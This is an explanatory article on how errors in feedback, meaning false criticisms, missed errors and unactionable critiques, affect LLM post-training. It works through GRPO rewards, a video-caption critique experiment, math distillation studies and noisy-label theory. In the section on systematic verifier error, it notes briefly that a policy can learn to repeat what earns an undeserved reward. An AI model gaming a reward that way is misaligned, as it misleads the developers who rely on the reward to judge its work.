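# Are False Criticisms Worse Than Missed Errors in Feedback-Based Training?

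## What can be wrong with feedback, and how does training use it?

A large language model is trained in two broad stages. In pretraining, it learns to continue text from the web and other sources. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant or a problem-solver, relying heavily on feedback, which consists of judgments about what the model wrote. These judgments come from paid annotators, programs that compare an answer with a key, and other models. All of these sources make mistakes, and the model is trained on the mistaken judgments as well as the correct ones.

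Experiments seem to disagree about which mistakes in feedback matter most. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (Cen, Li and colleagues, 2026) deliberately damaged the written critiques that a video-captioning model learned from, and found that critiques with false claims did the most harm. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) put errors into the rewards of models learning arithmetic, and found that the lasting harm came from wrong answers that the checker accepted.

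The sum 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 is of the kind Egashira and colleagues used. In answer A, the subtraction gives −661.119, and adding 740.756 gives 79.637, which is correct. Answer B has the same subtraction but an error in the addition, which gives 80.637. A critic, meaning any person, program or model that looks for faults in an output, then checks both answers.

If the critic says the subtraction in A should have given −651.119, that is a *false criticism*, because A has no such error. If the critic finds no error in B, that is a *missed error*. If the critic says only that B's answer is wrong, that is *unactionable feedback*, because the comment is true but doesn't identify which step to redo or what that step should give. A critic who wrote "the addition should give 79.637" would have avoided all three problems.

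Cen and colleagues make nearly the same distinctions for critiques of film clip captions. If a caption says a man is wearing white when he is wearing black, a good critique says that he is wearing black, not white. An incomplete critique omits the error, and a non-constructive one says only that he is not wearing white. An inaccurate critique may say that he is wearing blue, not white, which is awkward to classify because it identifies a real error but corrects it wrongly. The inaccurate category also includes invented errors in correct captions, which are false criticisms in the strict sense.

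A long critique can also go wrong in several ways at once. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, an OpenAI paper on models that review code, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) ask the reader to compare a critique that correctly describes a serious bug but adds a false claim with one that raises two minor but accurate quibbles. They had reviewers rate separately whether a critique caught a known bug, whether it left out anything severe, and whether it contained invented bugs or nitpicks. It makes sense to count errors separately too, claim by claim. Nitpicks are a further nuisance because they are true but hardly worth saying.

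All of this assumes that someone has decided what counts as a fault. If an answer reaches the correct result, 79.637, through two errors that cancel out, approving it is correct when only the result counts but a missed error when the steps count too. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty reward checkers, points out that the designer's intended reward is already a choice.

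### Four uses of feedback

Cen and colleagues collected about 20,000 records, each with a model's caption, an expert's critique of it and the corrected caption. Training can use such a record in several ways, and the same mistake affects the model differently depending on which is used.

**A label.** A model can learn to answer "yes" to the corrected caption and "no" to the original, and so become a critic itself. In reasoning tasks, a label may mark either the final answer or each step as right or wrong, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). A wrong label affects the policy (the model under training, viewed as a probability distribution over outputs) only indirectly, by shaping the critic whose verdicts then shape the policy. Such errors are common even in careful work. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) puts the share of wrong annotations at about 20 percent in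 PRM800K, a set of labels that well-trained annotators gave to steps in mathematical solutions.

When the verdict is used as a **reward**, it becomes a number that the policy learns to raise. The older method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert describes in three steps. Developers first apply supervised fine-tuning (SFT), teaching the model to imitate chosen examples. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model that predicts them. Finally, the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which *Tulu 3* (2024) named, keeps this objective but replaces the reward model with a checking function. The policy gets a fixed reward if its answer matches the key or satisfies the stated constraints, and no reward otherwise. A checker that returns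 only right or wrong is called a *verifier*.

RLVR often runs on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method of *DeepSeekMath*. The policy answers the same prompt several times, and GRPO scores each answer against the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Here rᵢ is the reward of answer i and Aᵢ is its advantage. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the policy does the sum four times, twice as in A and twice as in B. Correct rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0, which give each right answer an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. If the verifier rejects one right answer, that answer and both wrong ones get −0.58, and the other right answer gets +1.73. If the verifier accepts one wrong answer, that answer and both right ones get +0.58, and the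 other wrong answer gets −1.73. In an evenly split group, the two errors therefore change the advantages by the same amounts, but with the signs reversed and the right and wrong answers swapped.

False criticisms and missed errors have different effects when a group has unequal numbers of right and wrong answers. If one answer in four is right, a false criticism of it makes all four rewards equal, and GRPO learns nothing from the prompt. A missed error in that group gives a wrong answer as large an advantage as the right one. If three answers in four are right, the pattern reverses. A missed error makes the rewards equal, and a false criticism pushes a right answer down as hard as the wrong one. So even in a single update, the harm from each error depends on how often the policy is right.

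A **preference pair** is two outputs for the same prompt, with the better one marked. The original and corrected captions already form such a pair. A reward model for RLHF usually learns from these pairs. Its loss is −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where r is an output's score and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, so the loss falls as the chosen output's score rises relative to the other's. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the policy on the pairs themselves. In both methods, only the difference between the outputs counts. A judge who invents a fault in A and a judge who misses a real fault in B may both rank B first, and the pair doesn't record why.

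A policy can learn to write critiques by imitating written ones, as it imitates any other text in SFT, and it can use a critique to revise its answer. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) combines the two. The policy answers, receives a critique, writes its own, and makes a second attempt from each critique. The rewards of the second attempts count towards the return on the first answer, and a further term in the objective trains the policy to model the critiques it receives.

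*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) arranges such methods by how much they compress feedback, from the full text of a critique to a single number. A reward of 0 gives no information about how to fix an answer, so every negative reward is unactionable by construction, and being unactionable can count as a defect only in written feedback. Whether a written critique is actionable also depends on the model that receives it. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) trains a critic for one particular model, and credits a critique only if it identifies a real weakness, that model follows it, and the targeted aspect improves.

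Most models are trained in several of these ways, one after another. Lambert reports that the openly documented Tülu 3 recipe used about a million examples for SFT, then about a million preference pairs, then RLVR on about 10,000 prompts.

### Two vocabularies and five measures

Researchers who study critics use "positive" to mean a reported fault, while those who study verifiers use it to mean an accepted answer. A "false positive" is therefore a false criticism in work on critics but a missed error in work on verifiers, and "false negative" is the reverse.

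| Term used here | Literature on critics | Literature on verifiers | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| False criticism: sound work, fault reported | false positive | false negative | α |
| Missed error: flawed work, no fault reported | false negative | false positive | β |

The false-criticism rate α is the share of sound outputs that the critic marks as flawed, and the miss rate β is the share of flawed outputs that it does not mark. A critic's *precision* is the share of its criticisms that are true. Its *recall* is the share of real faults that it reports, which is 1 − β when each flawed output counts as one fault.

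Precision and recall also mean different things for critics and verifiers. For a verifier, precision is the share of accepted answers that are right, and recall is the share of right answers that it accepts. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based checkers of mathematical answers reach a precision of at least 0.99 and an average recall of 0.86 to 0.93. Almost all the answers these checkers accept are therefore right, but they wrongly reject an average of 7 to 14 percent of right answers. For a critic, the same figures would mean that it almost never complains wrongly and overlooks a few faults.

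The translation does not change Youden's J, defined as J = 1 − α − β, which *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) uses to summarize a noisy verifier. A perfect critic has J = 1. At J = 0, the critic is useless because it marks sound and flawed work as flawed equally often, and below 0 it marks sound work as flawed more often than flawed work. If the reward is 1 or 0, a sound output receives 1 − α on average and a flawed one receives β, so J is the difference between their average rewards. J does not show which type of error is more frequent, since a critic with α = 0.10 and β = 0.20 has J = 0.70, and so does one with α = 0.20 and β = 0.10.

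Real checkers make both kinds of error, at very different rates. In figures that Gupta and Joshi collect for MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 mathematics problems, a rule-based checker had α = 0.104 and β = 0, while a language model used as a checker had α = 0.162 and β = 0.336. On other test sets, a specialised reward model rejected 39.2 percent of correct answers and accepted 2.0 percent of wrong ones.

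### The same critic on different work

The number of errors of each kind in the training data depends on both the critic's error rates and the *base rate of flaws*, the share of outputs that are actually flawed. For example, the critic with α = 0.10 and β = 0.20 might check a thousand outputs from a policy that seldom errs, then a thousand from one that errs more often than not.

| | 100 of 1,000 flawed | 600 of 1,000 flawed |
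|---|---|---|
| True criticisms | 80 | 480 |
| False criticisms | 90 | 40 |
| All criticisms | 170 | 520 |
| Missed errors | 20 | 120 |
| Precision | 47% | 92% |

The critic has the same error rates in both columns, but more than half of its criticisms are false in the left-hand column, while nearly all are correct in the right-hand one. False criticisms and missed errors are equally numerous when the base rate of errors equals α / (α + β), here one third. Below that, false criticisms outnumber missed errors. As a policy improves in training, it moves from the right-hand column towards the left, so a growing share of the criticism it receives is false even if the critic never gets worse.

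That last condition holds only for *random error*, where the chance of a mistake depends solely on whether the output is sound or flawed. Egashira and colleagues contrast this with *systematic error*, which depends on some feature of the task or the output. One verifier in their experiments rejects right answers that contain a certain formatting mark, and another accepts wrong answers that are close enough to the key. Answer B is off by about 1.3 percent, so a verifier with a 2 percent tolerance would always accept it.

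With systematic errors, α and β can change during training because the policy can learn to avoid what triggers a false criticism or to repeat what earns an undeserved reward. They can also change because the work being judged changes. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier without an answer key whose miss rate rose from 0.32 to 0.83 as it judged increasingly strong models. It rejected 49.0 percent of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems but 0.6 percent of those to the easiest quarter, so a single α would be inaccurate for almost all the problems it judges.

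Anyone comparing the two errors therefore has to state what is held equal. If 100 of 1,000 outputs are flawed, a 10 percent rate for each error produces 90 false criticisms of the 900 sound outputs and 10 missed errors among the flawed ones. A study that equalises rates and one that equalises numbers could therefore reach opposite conclusions without either being wrong.

The effort needed to remove each kind of error shifts in the same way. A reviewer finds false criticisms by rechecking the outputs that the critic marked as flawed, and missed errors by rechecking the outputs it passed. In the left-hand column of the table, the reviewer must recheck about two marked outputs to find one false criticism and about 40 passed outputs to find one missed error. In the right-hand column, it takes 13 marked outputs to find one false criticism and four passed outputs to find one missed error.

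Developers often have to choose between false criticisms and missed errors, because making a critic stricter or more lenient trades one for the other. McAleese and colleagues gave their code critic a search procedure with an adjustable bonus for every passage it singles out, and longer critiques tend to catch more bugs but also invent more. Where to set the bonus and where to send the reviewers depend on which error harms the trained model more, at equal numbers or at equal rates, and how much effort it takes to remove each one.

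## What happens when critiques are damaged on purpose?

Cen and colleagues' video-captioning experiment is the most direct comparison of false, incomplete and unactionable critiques. They trained the same model on sets of expert critiques that language models had damaged in different ways. False claims did the most harm on every task. This supports the view that a false criticism is worse than a missed error, but the sets also differed in how much damage they contained and how far it could spread.

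### The experiment and its scores

Each triplet contains a draft caption, a critique and a corrected caption. A model writes the draft, and the expert writes what is wrong or missing and how to fix it. A model then rewrites the caption from the critique, and the expert revises the critique until the new caption is accurate. In one record, the draft describes "bluish-green" hands throwing two tomatoes at a sheet of glass in front of a panelled wall. The expert writes that the wall appears to be a garage door, the hands are light-skinned, and the shadow on the wall seems to be a person's. The corrected caption includes all three points.

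Cen and colleagues held back 5,000 of their roughly 20,000 triplets for testing and used the rest for supervised fine-tuning of Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that takes video and text as input. They scored the model on three tasks. In captioning, the model describes a clip, and BLEU-4 measures the overlap between its caption and the reference in word sequences up to four words long. In reward modelling, the model rates the draft and corrected captions of the same clip and is right if it rates the corrected one higher, so guessing would give 50 percent. In critique writing, BLEU-4 measures the overlap between the model's critique and the expert's.

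For the inaccurate set, a language model either inserted a false point into each critique or replaced a true detail with a plausible wrong one. In the tomato record, for example, it might add that the door handle is silver when it is gold, or say that the hands are dark-skinned. For the incomplete set, the model deleted a point, which in the tomato record might be the one about the hands. For the set without fixes, it kept the complaints and removed the corrections, so the tomato critique would say only that the hands are not bluish-green.

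| Critiques used in training | Captioning (BLEU-4) | Reward modelling (% right) | Critique writing (BLEU-4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, with quality check | 18.2 | 89.8 | 41.7 |
| Expert, without quality check | 14.8 | 73.1 | 35.7 |
| Expert, fixes removed | 13.4 | 67.2 | 32.9 |
| Expert, incomplete | 12.5 | 56.6 | 28.7 |
| Expert, inaccurate | 12.1 | 47.1 | 21.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the video | 12.7 | 62.0 | 26.2 |
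| Gemini 2.5 Pro, without the video | 10.9 | 44.5 | 21.1 |

The three damaged sets rank in the same order on all three tasks, but the gaps between them vary a lot. In captioning, inaccurate critiques lower the score by 6.1 points and incomplete ones by 5.7. Cen and colleagues report a single score for each set, with no spread across repeated runs, so this 0.4-point difference could easily be chance. The gap between inaccurate and incomplete critiques is much wider in reward modelling, at 9.5 points, and in critique writing, at 6.8.

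Before any training, Qwen3-VL-8B scored only 38.4 percent at reward modelling because it preferred the drafts. Training on inaccurate critiques raised its score to slightly below chance, so the training made the model roughly indifferent rather than reversing its judgment.

In critique writing, the scoring method probably favours the inaccurate set. BLEU-4 penalises outputs shorter than the reference, and a model that learns from critiques with missing points or fixes is likely to write short critiques. The inaccurate critiques kept their length and still produced the lowest score of the three, which makes their last place in the ranking more convincing.

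Two other rows are harder to explain. In the quality check, a second annotator corrects the first one's mistakes. Leaving it out lowered the reward modelling score by 16.7 points, about three-quarters of the drop from removing the fixes, even though the annotators were the top 3 percent of more than 600 applicants. When Gemini 2.5 Pro had to invent critiques from the draft alone, without the video, they did only slightly more harm than expert critiques with one false point. If most expert critiques have several points, one false point should leave them far more useful than invented ones.

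### What each edit did to a critique

Cen and colleagues made one edit to each critique in the inaccurate and incomplete sets. One edit alters a larger share of a short critique than of a long one, and what it changes also depends on the kind of edit. The table below counts the effect on a critique with three true points and on a critique with one.

| Edit | Three true points | One true point |
|---|---|---|
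| Insert a false point | 3 of 4 criticisms true, 3 of 3 faults reported | 1 of 2 criticisms true, 1 of 1 faults reported |
| Replace a true point | 2 of 3 true, 2 of 3 reported | 0 of 1 true, 0 of 1 reported |
| Delete a point | 2 of 2 true, 2 of 3 reported | No criticism, 0 of 1 reported |
| Remove all fixes | 3 of 3 true, 3 of 3 reported | Usually 1 of 1 true, 1 of 1 reported |

An insertion only adds a false criticism. A replacement also removes a true claim, so it lowers both precision and recall. Cen and colleagues nevertheless list the inaccurate set as having intact recall, and they don't score insertions and replacements separately. They told the editing model to keep phrases such as "not white", so a critique changed to "blue, not white" still identifies the fault. But the edit removes the correct colour, and if the expert never wrote such a phrase, it may remove any mention of the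 fault too.

Deletion caused a different problem when a critique had only one point. The editing model replaced such critiques with the sentence that the experts use for a flawless caption: "The caption is accurate and requires no edits." The incomplete set therefore mixes, in unknown proportions, critiques that omit an error but keep their other corrections and critiques that wrongly call a flawed caption accurate.

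The same all-clear appears in the set without fixes. When a critique consisted only of suggestions, the editing model removed them all and substituted the all-clear. Some of the harm that the table attributes to missing fixes therefore comes from missed errors, and unactionable feedback alone may be less damaging than the figures of 13.4, 67.2 and 32.9 suggest.

The inaccurate set did worse than the incomplete one, even though some differences between the edits should have made it milder by comparison. For deletions, the instructions favoured relatively significant points that contradicted the caption, while a replacement could change any factual detail. The instructions also allowed insertions that were merely irrelevant. The editing model had only the captioning instructions, the draft and the critique, and did not have the video, so some insertions meant to be false may have been true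 by chance.

It isn't entirely clear which model edited the critiques. Cen and colleagues credit Gemini 2.5 Pro in their main text, but their appendix lists GPT-4.1 for insertions, replacements and deletions, and Gemini only for removing fixes. If the appendix is correct, the same model edited the inaccurate and incomplete critiques, but a different one produced the set without fixes, so comparing that set with either of the others also involves a change of editor.

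### Did the damage reach the captions?

The bigger uncertainty is whether Cen and colleagues used the damaged critiques to regenerate the corrected captions, the third part of each triplet. In normal use, a model writes the corrected caption from the critique, so the regenerated captions would contain errors too. If they kept the original corrected captions, only the critiques changed. They don't specify which they did in their descriptions of the damage or the training data.

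The training data consists of seven kinds of exercise. Three contain no critique: writing a caption, judging whether a caption is accurate, and improving a caption directly. The model writes a critique in two others and reads one in the remaining two. The reward-modelling test uses the same format as the judging exercise, in which the model answers "yes" to corrected captions and "no" to flawed drafts. If the original captions were kept, damaging the critiques would leave every judging example correct.

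Reward accuracy fell from 89.8 to 47.1 percent with inaccurate critiques. A version of the model that Cen and colleagues trained only to write captions, with no practice at judging them, scored 50.9 percent. It is hard to see how thousands of correct examples of the tested task could leave a model worse off than none. The simplest explanation is that the corrected captions changed along with the critiques, though bad critiques elsewhere in the training mix could have interfered, or the damaged runs could have used a different mix of exercises.

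The model trained only on captions scored 12.0 on captioning, almost the same as the 12.1 for inaccurate critiques and 12.5 for incomplete ones. These scores are consistent with either damaged captions or intact captions and critiques that had stopped helping.

If the captions did change, the experiment measured the effect of wrong labels as well as wrong critiques. Suppose a draft has three faults. After an insertion, the reviser fixes all three but adds an invented detail. After a deletion, the reviser fixes two and leaves one. Both corrected captions contain one fault, but the invented detail appears only in the caption marked as better, so the model can learn to prefer it. The leftover fault also appears in the draft, so it gives the model no reason to prefer either caption. This could explain why false claims did so much more harm in reward modelling than in captioning.

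The undamaged training set already contains false criticisms as negative examples. In one exercise, the model judges whether a critique is accurate and constructive. It should answer "yes" to the expert's critique of a draft and to an all-clear on a corrected caption. It should answer "no" to an all-clear on a flawed draft and to a critique of a corrected caption with an inserted or replaced error. The best model in the table had therefore seen many false criticisms and false all-clears, but each was marked as bad, whereas the harm in the other runs came from bad feedback presented as good.

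Damaged critiques could also have introduced contradictory examples into this exercise. If a deletion turned the expert's critique into an all-clear, the same draft with the same all-clear would appear once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". Inaccurate critiques would cause a less direct conflict, since the model would learn to approve false criticisms of drafts but reject false criticisms of corrected captions. Cen and colleagues don't describe how they handled these cases.

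### Other experiments on the content of critiques

A study of mathematical reasoning avoids the uncertainty about the targets. In *Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement*, Kapusuzoglu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B to take its own first answer and a critique and reproduce a better answer that a larger model had written. At test time, the model saw only the problem. For about 10,000 problems, they kept the first and target answers the same and changed only the critiques. They repeated each run with three random seeds.

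| Critique in training | MATH-500 | AMC23 | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific and relevant | 55.5 ± 0.6 | 31.7 ± 1.4 | 12.2 ± 1.9 |
| Generic | 54.0 ± 0.4 | 26.7 ± 1.4 | 7.8 ± 1.9 |
| Specific, but from another problem | 53.3 ± 0.5 | 18.3 ± 1.7 | 6.7 ± 0.0 |

The generic critique was always "The answer is incorrect. Please review and provide a corrected solution." This unactionable feedback did less harm than a detailed critique of errors that the model hadn't made. So false criticism can hurt even when the targets stay correct, which makes Cen and colleagues' ranking more believable at its two ends. The evidence is uneven across benchmarks, though. On AMC23, which has 40 competition problems, the gap between generic and irrelevant critiques is a little over three problems. On AIME24, which has 30, it is a third of a problem. On GSM8K, a set of easier problems, all three versions scored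 between 85.5 and 85.7.

An irrelevant critique is also a crude false criticism. Because it discusses a different problem, a model could learn to disregard it more easily than a plausible claim about the right one. It also misses the real error, so, like a replaced point, it combines false criticism with a missed error. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues had no set in which the critique approved a wrong answer, so their result compares false criticism with unactionable feedback, not with missed errors alone.

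They also ran an experiment on what they call critique correctness, which varied the share of first answers that were right, from none to all, rather than the accuracy of the critiques. The average score peaked at 39.9 percent with an even mix, compared with 38.6 percent with only right answers and 36.8 percent with only wrong ones. This suggests that a model benefits from seeing approval of sound work as well as criticism of flawed work.

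*Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) varies the content of feedback in another kind of training. A small student model solves problems, and a teacher model scores each word it writes. When an answer is wrong, the teacher lists the errors, the student rewrites its solution starting from the last error, and the teacher uses the critique to score the rewrite. The student averaged 54.57 percent on six mathematics benchmarks when training used both the critique and the reference answer. Its average was 1.46 points lower with generic feedback in place of both, and 5.90 points lower with the reference answer alone. These are single runs, and differences below about half a point are within the usual variation between seeds.

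When the teacher in that study was checked separately without the reference answer, another model judged 73 to 81 percent of the errors it reported to be real. The full method still beat ordinary distillation by 4.57 points, so a critic can evidently make a fair number of false criticisms and be useful, at least when it comments only on answers known to be wrong. The teacher's precision may have been higher during training, since it had the reference answer then.

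Natural errors are common in other critique data too. In *Critique Fine-Tuning* (2025), Wang, Yue and Chen trained models to write critiques and checked 50 of the training critiques by hand. About 20 percent had inaccuracies, including misjudged correct steps, missed errors and imprecise explanations. They report that critique quality notably affects the results, but they don't separate the effects of these faults. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues later compared two versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained by this method. The official model, trained on GPT-4o's critiques, averaged 48.9 percent. Their own version, trained on critiques from a weaker open model, averaged 46.9 percent. The two-point difference can't be credited to critique accuracy alone, because different teams trained the two versions and critics also differ in style, detail and coverage.

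*OS-Oracle* (2025), a study of critics for agents that operate computer interfaces, reports a sharper effect, in which training on actions that a GPT model had labelled as wrong made the critic worse than the baseline. The paper's explanation is that many of the labels were noise, which would make them false criticisms of sound actions. This is plausible, but the paper inferred it from the poor score rather than from a count of wrong labels.

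Training critics with reinforcement learning brings a further problem, because the reward usually depends on the critic's final verdict. *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) points out that a critic has a 50 percent chance of guessing correctly whether an answer is right, so a critique full of false steps can still earn a reward. The paper proposes having a model revise the answer several times using the critique, then scoring the critique by the quality of the revisions. A verdict-based score would also have missed most of the damage in the video experiment, because a critique that makes one false point about a flawed caption still correctly concludes that the caption needs work.

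### A dose-matched experiment

A cleaner test would start from critiques that annotators have split into separate points and checked one by one. The main comparison would use only drafts with at least two real faults, so that removing one point would never leave a critique that reports no faults. Each critique would have four versions: intact, with one false point added, with one true point removed, and with both changes. The video experiment mixed this last type, a replacement, with insertions.

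Let Y(f, m) be the trained model's score, where f is 1 if the critiques contain an added false point and m is 1 if they lack a true one. Then:

- harm of a false criticism = Y(0,0) − Y(1,0)
- harm of a missed error = Y(0,0) − Y(0,1)
- extra harm when both occur together = Y(1,0) + Y(0,1) − Y(0,0) − Y(1,1)

If the first quantity exceeds the second, false criticisms are worse than an equal number of missed errors. If the third is well above zero, replacements do more harm than their two parts would separately. That would also mean the inaccurate set in the video experiment overstated the harm of false criticism alone.

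The edits in each version would have to match in size as well as number. With 15,000 training records, the researchers could edit the same 3,000 in every version, then repeat the experiment with 1,500 and 6,000 to see how the harm grows. They would remove true points at random rather than by importance, and match each with an added false point of similar length about the same aspect of the clip. Annotators would watch the clip to confirm that each added point is false. A fifth version would remove the fix from one point and leave the other points unchanged. A sixth would have the language model reword the critique without changing its content, to test whether rewriting by a model is itself harmful.

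Whole-critique errors need their own comparison, since an all-clear on a flawed caption is a bigger mistake than one missing point. The researchers could attach a false criticism to 3,000 sound captions in one run, using corrected captions as the sound ones, and an all-clear to 3,000 flawed drafts in another. Both runs would then have the same number of errors, but matching the rates α and β would require a second pair of runs if sound and flawed captions were not equally common.

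Researchers would train every version twice, once with the original corrected captions and once with captions regenerated from the edited critiques. If false criticisms were worse than missed errors only with regenerated captions, the harm would come through the captions, and a developer could prevent much of it by checking those alone. If they were worse with the original captions too, the critique text would itself be harmful, as the irrelevant critiques were in mathematics. The exercise that uses false criticisms as negative examples would either stay identical in all versions or be left out.

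With six versions, two treatments of the captions and three seeds, the main comparison requires 36 training runs at each dose. Mathematics might be a sensible place to start, because programs can check many of the claims. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues needed about eight GPU-hours to train on 100,000 examples, so 36 runs of that size would take fewer than 300 GPU-hours, plus the work of writing and checking the critiques. The scoring should count the true and false points in the trained model's own critiques, because word overlap with an expert's text can't distinguish a model that invents faults from one that overlooks them.

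## What does the theory of noisy labels say about one-sided errors?

Cen and colleagues damaged whole critiques, but many critics and reward models learn from simpler labels that mark each output as flawed or sound. Researchers have studied learning from wrong labels since the 1980s, and they have exact results for random errors. In these results, false criticisms and missed errors shift the trained critic's verdicts in opposite directions, and by the same amount when their rates are equal.

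Two judges are involved here. The *labeller* is the person or program that supplies the labels, with false-criticism rate α and miss rate β. The critic is the model that learns from them. Let p be the true probability that an output with features x is flawed. It can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, because the features may not settle the question. The labeller flags a flawed output with probability 1 − β and a sound one with probability α, so:

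P(flagged | x) = (1 − β)p + α(1 − p) = α + (1 − α − β)p

The multiplier of p is Youden's J. In *Learning with Noisy Labels*, Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013) derive this equation for random errors, which they call class-conditional noise. With enough data, a critic trained on labels with such errors will estimate the left-hand side, but its developer wants it to estimate p.

### The ranking survives and the cut-off moves

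In the table below, three labellers have the same J of 0.7 but divide their errors differently. Each entry is the probability that a labeller flags an output.

| True probability of a flaw | α = 0.3, β = 0 | α = β = 0.15 | α = 0, β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| 0.4 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.63 |

Every column rises from top to bottom, and this holds for any J above 0. A developer who only wants to rank outputs, for example to send the most doubtful to a reviewer, can therefore use the critic's scores as they are. In *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise*, Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues (2013) make the same point about the curve that plots true flags against false ones as the cut-off varies. Clean and noisy labels lead to the same curve, but a given cut-off falls at a different point on it.

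A critic that flags at even odds flags whenever P(flagged | x) is above 0.5. In terms of the true probability, that means:

p > (0.5 − α) / J

With α = 0.3 and β = 0, the critic flags anything with a true flaw probability above 0.29. The cut-off rises to 0.71 with α = 0 and β = 0.3, and stays at 0.5 when α = β. The shift can be large at realistic error rates. If errors were random, a critic trained on labels from the specialised reward model in Gupta and Joshi's survey (α = 0.392, β = 0.02) would have a cut-off of 0.18. One trained on labels from the language model (α = 0.162, β = 0.336) would have a cut-off of 0.67.

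The shift does no harm if no outputs fall between the old and new cut-offs. If the features always determine whether an output contains an error, p is either 0 or 1, and the critic's verdicts stay correct as long as α and β are both below 0.5. The shift can add mistakes when the features leave some doubt. For 100 outputs with p = 0.4, a critic with the 0.29 cut-off flags them all and makes 60 false criticisms, whereas a critic with the right cut-off would pass them all and miss 40 errors. For 100 outputs with p = 0.6, a critic with the 0.71 cut-off passes them all and misses 60 errors, whereas a critic with the right cut-off would make 40 false criticisms. Each shift adds 20 mistakes.

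The two kinds of wrong label are still not equally harmful in practice, because outputs aren't spread evenly over the range of p. If most outputs are sound, more of them probably lie between 0.29 and 0.5 than between 0.5 and 0.71, so false criticisms do more damage at equal rates. At equal numbers, missed errors do more damage, because a wrong label on the rarer class moves the cut-off further. Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs are flawed and the labeller gets 30 labels wrong. If all 30 are false criticisms, α is 0.033 and the cut-off moves to 0.48. If all 30 are missed errors, β is 0.3 and the cut-off moves to 0.71.

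### Correcting the loss

If the developer knows α and β, the simplest repair is to move the cut-off back so that the critic flags when P(flagged | x) exceeds (1 + α − β)/2. This cut-off is 0.65 for the labeller that makes only false criticisms and 0.35 for the one that only misses errors. Natarajan and colleagues show that weighting mistakes during training can have the same effect. With α = 0.3 and β = 0, a mistake on a flagged example gets a weight of 0.35 and a mistake on an unflagged one gets 0.65, because the flags are the less reliable labels.

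They also give a correction that works for nearly any loss, the measure of prediction error that training tries to lower. Write ℓ_F for the critic's loss on an output if the right answer is "flawed" and ℓ_S for its loss if the right answer is "sound". The corrected losses are:

- flagged output: [(1 − α)ℓ_F − βℓ_S] / J
- unflagged output: [(1 − β)ℓ_S − αℓ_F] / J

On average, the corrected losses equal the losses that correct labels would have given. With α = 0.3 and β = 0, the loss on a flagged output stays at ℓ_F, and the loss on an unflagged one becomes 1.43ℓ_S − 0.43ℓ_F. Out of ten sound outputs, the labeller passes seven and flags three. The seven contribute 10ℓ_S − 3ℓ_F and the three contribute 3ℓ_F, so the total is 10ℓ_S, the same as with correct labels. The correction can't identify the three false criticisms, but it cancels their effect on the sum. Later work applies the same idea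 to policy gradients and preference data.

The correction must be correct for both sound and flawed outputs, which gives two equations, so it needs both error rates and not just J. If a developer has labels with α = 0.3 and β = 0 but corrects them as though α were 0 and β were 0.3, the cut-off moves from 0.29 to 0.07, which is further from the correct 0.5 than it was without any correction.

Natarajan and colleagues found their methods fairly robust on six small datasets when they misstated the error rates by up to 0.4. But the true rates were equal in that test, and misstating both by the same amount in the same direction leaves the implied cut-off at 0.5. The test is therefore weak evidence about what happens when a developer is wrong about which rate is higher.

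Another problem is that the corrected loss can be negative, as *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) points out. For an unflagged output in the example above, the term −0.43ℓ_F keeps falling as the critic grows more certain that the output is sound. If the loss has no upper limit, like the usual log loss, a large model could lower its training loss indefinitely by becoming overconfident about examples it has memorised.

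### Finding the error rates

Natarajan and colleagues tuned the rates by cross-validation on noisy labels, training on part of the data and testing on the rest. This is risky when α and β differ. If the test measures plain accuracy against the noisy labels, the uncorrected cut-off will score highest given enough data, because it best predicts those labels.

One way round this is to minimise *balanced error*, the average of the critic's own false-criticism and miss rates. *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, Van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015) shows that a developer can do this without knowing the labeller's rates. Noisy labels shrink every critic's measured J by the same factor, so the critic with the best balanced error on noisy labels also has the best one on clean labels. But minimising balanced error also fixes how much each kind of error counts,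 because it sets the cut-off at the base rate of flaws. If one output in ten is flawed, the critic flags anything with a flaw probability above 0.1, which makes sense only if a missed error is nine times as bad as a false criticism.

A developer can sometimes estimate α and β from the noisy labels themselves. If some kinds of output are certainly sound, the labeller flags them at rate α, the lowest value that P(flagged | x) can take. If some are certainly flawed, the labeller flags them at rate 1 − β, the highest value. Without such clear cases, the data are ambiguous. A flag rate that never falls below 0.3 might come from a labeller that invents faults or from work that always has a fair chance of being flawed. This ambiguity disappears under a condition that Blanchard and colleagues call *mutual irreducibility*, which means that neither class of output can be a mixture of the other class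 and something else. A developer can avoid relying on this condition by having experts check a sample of flagged and unflagged outputs.

### How much more data noisy labels require

*Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) introduced the basic model of random label noise with the example of a customs official who learns to recognise smugglers from searches that sometimes give the wrong result. Each label is wrong with the same probability η, so α = β = η and J = 1 − 2η. A rule that misclassifies a share d of travellers disagrees with the labels at a rate of η + (1 − 2η)d.

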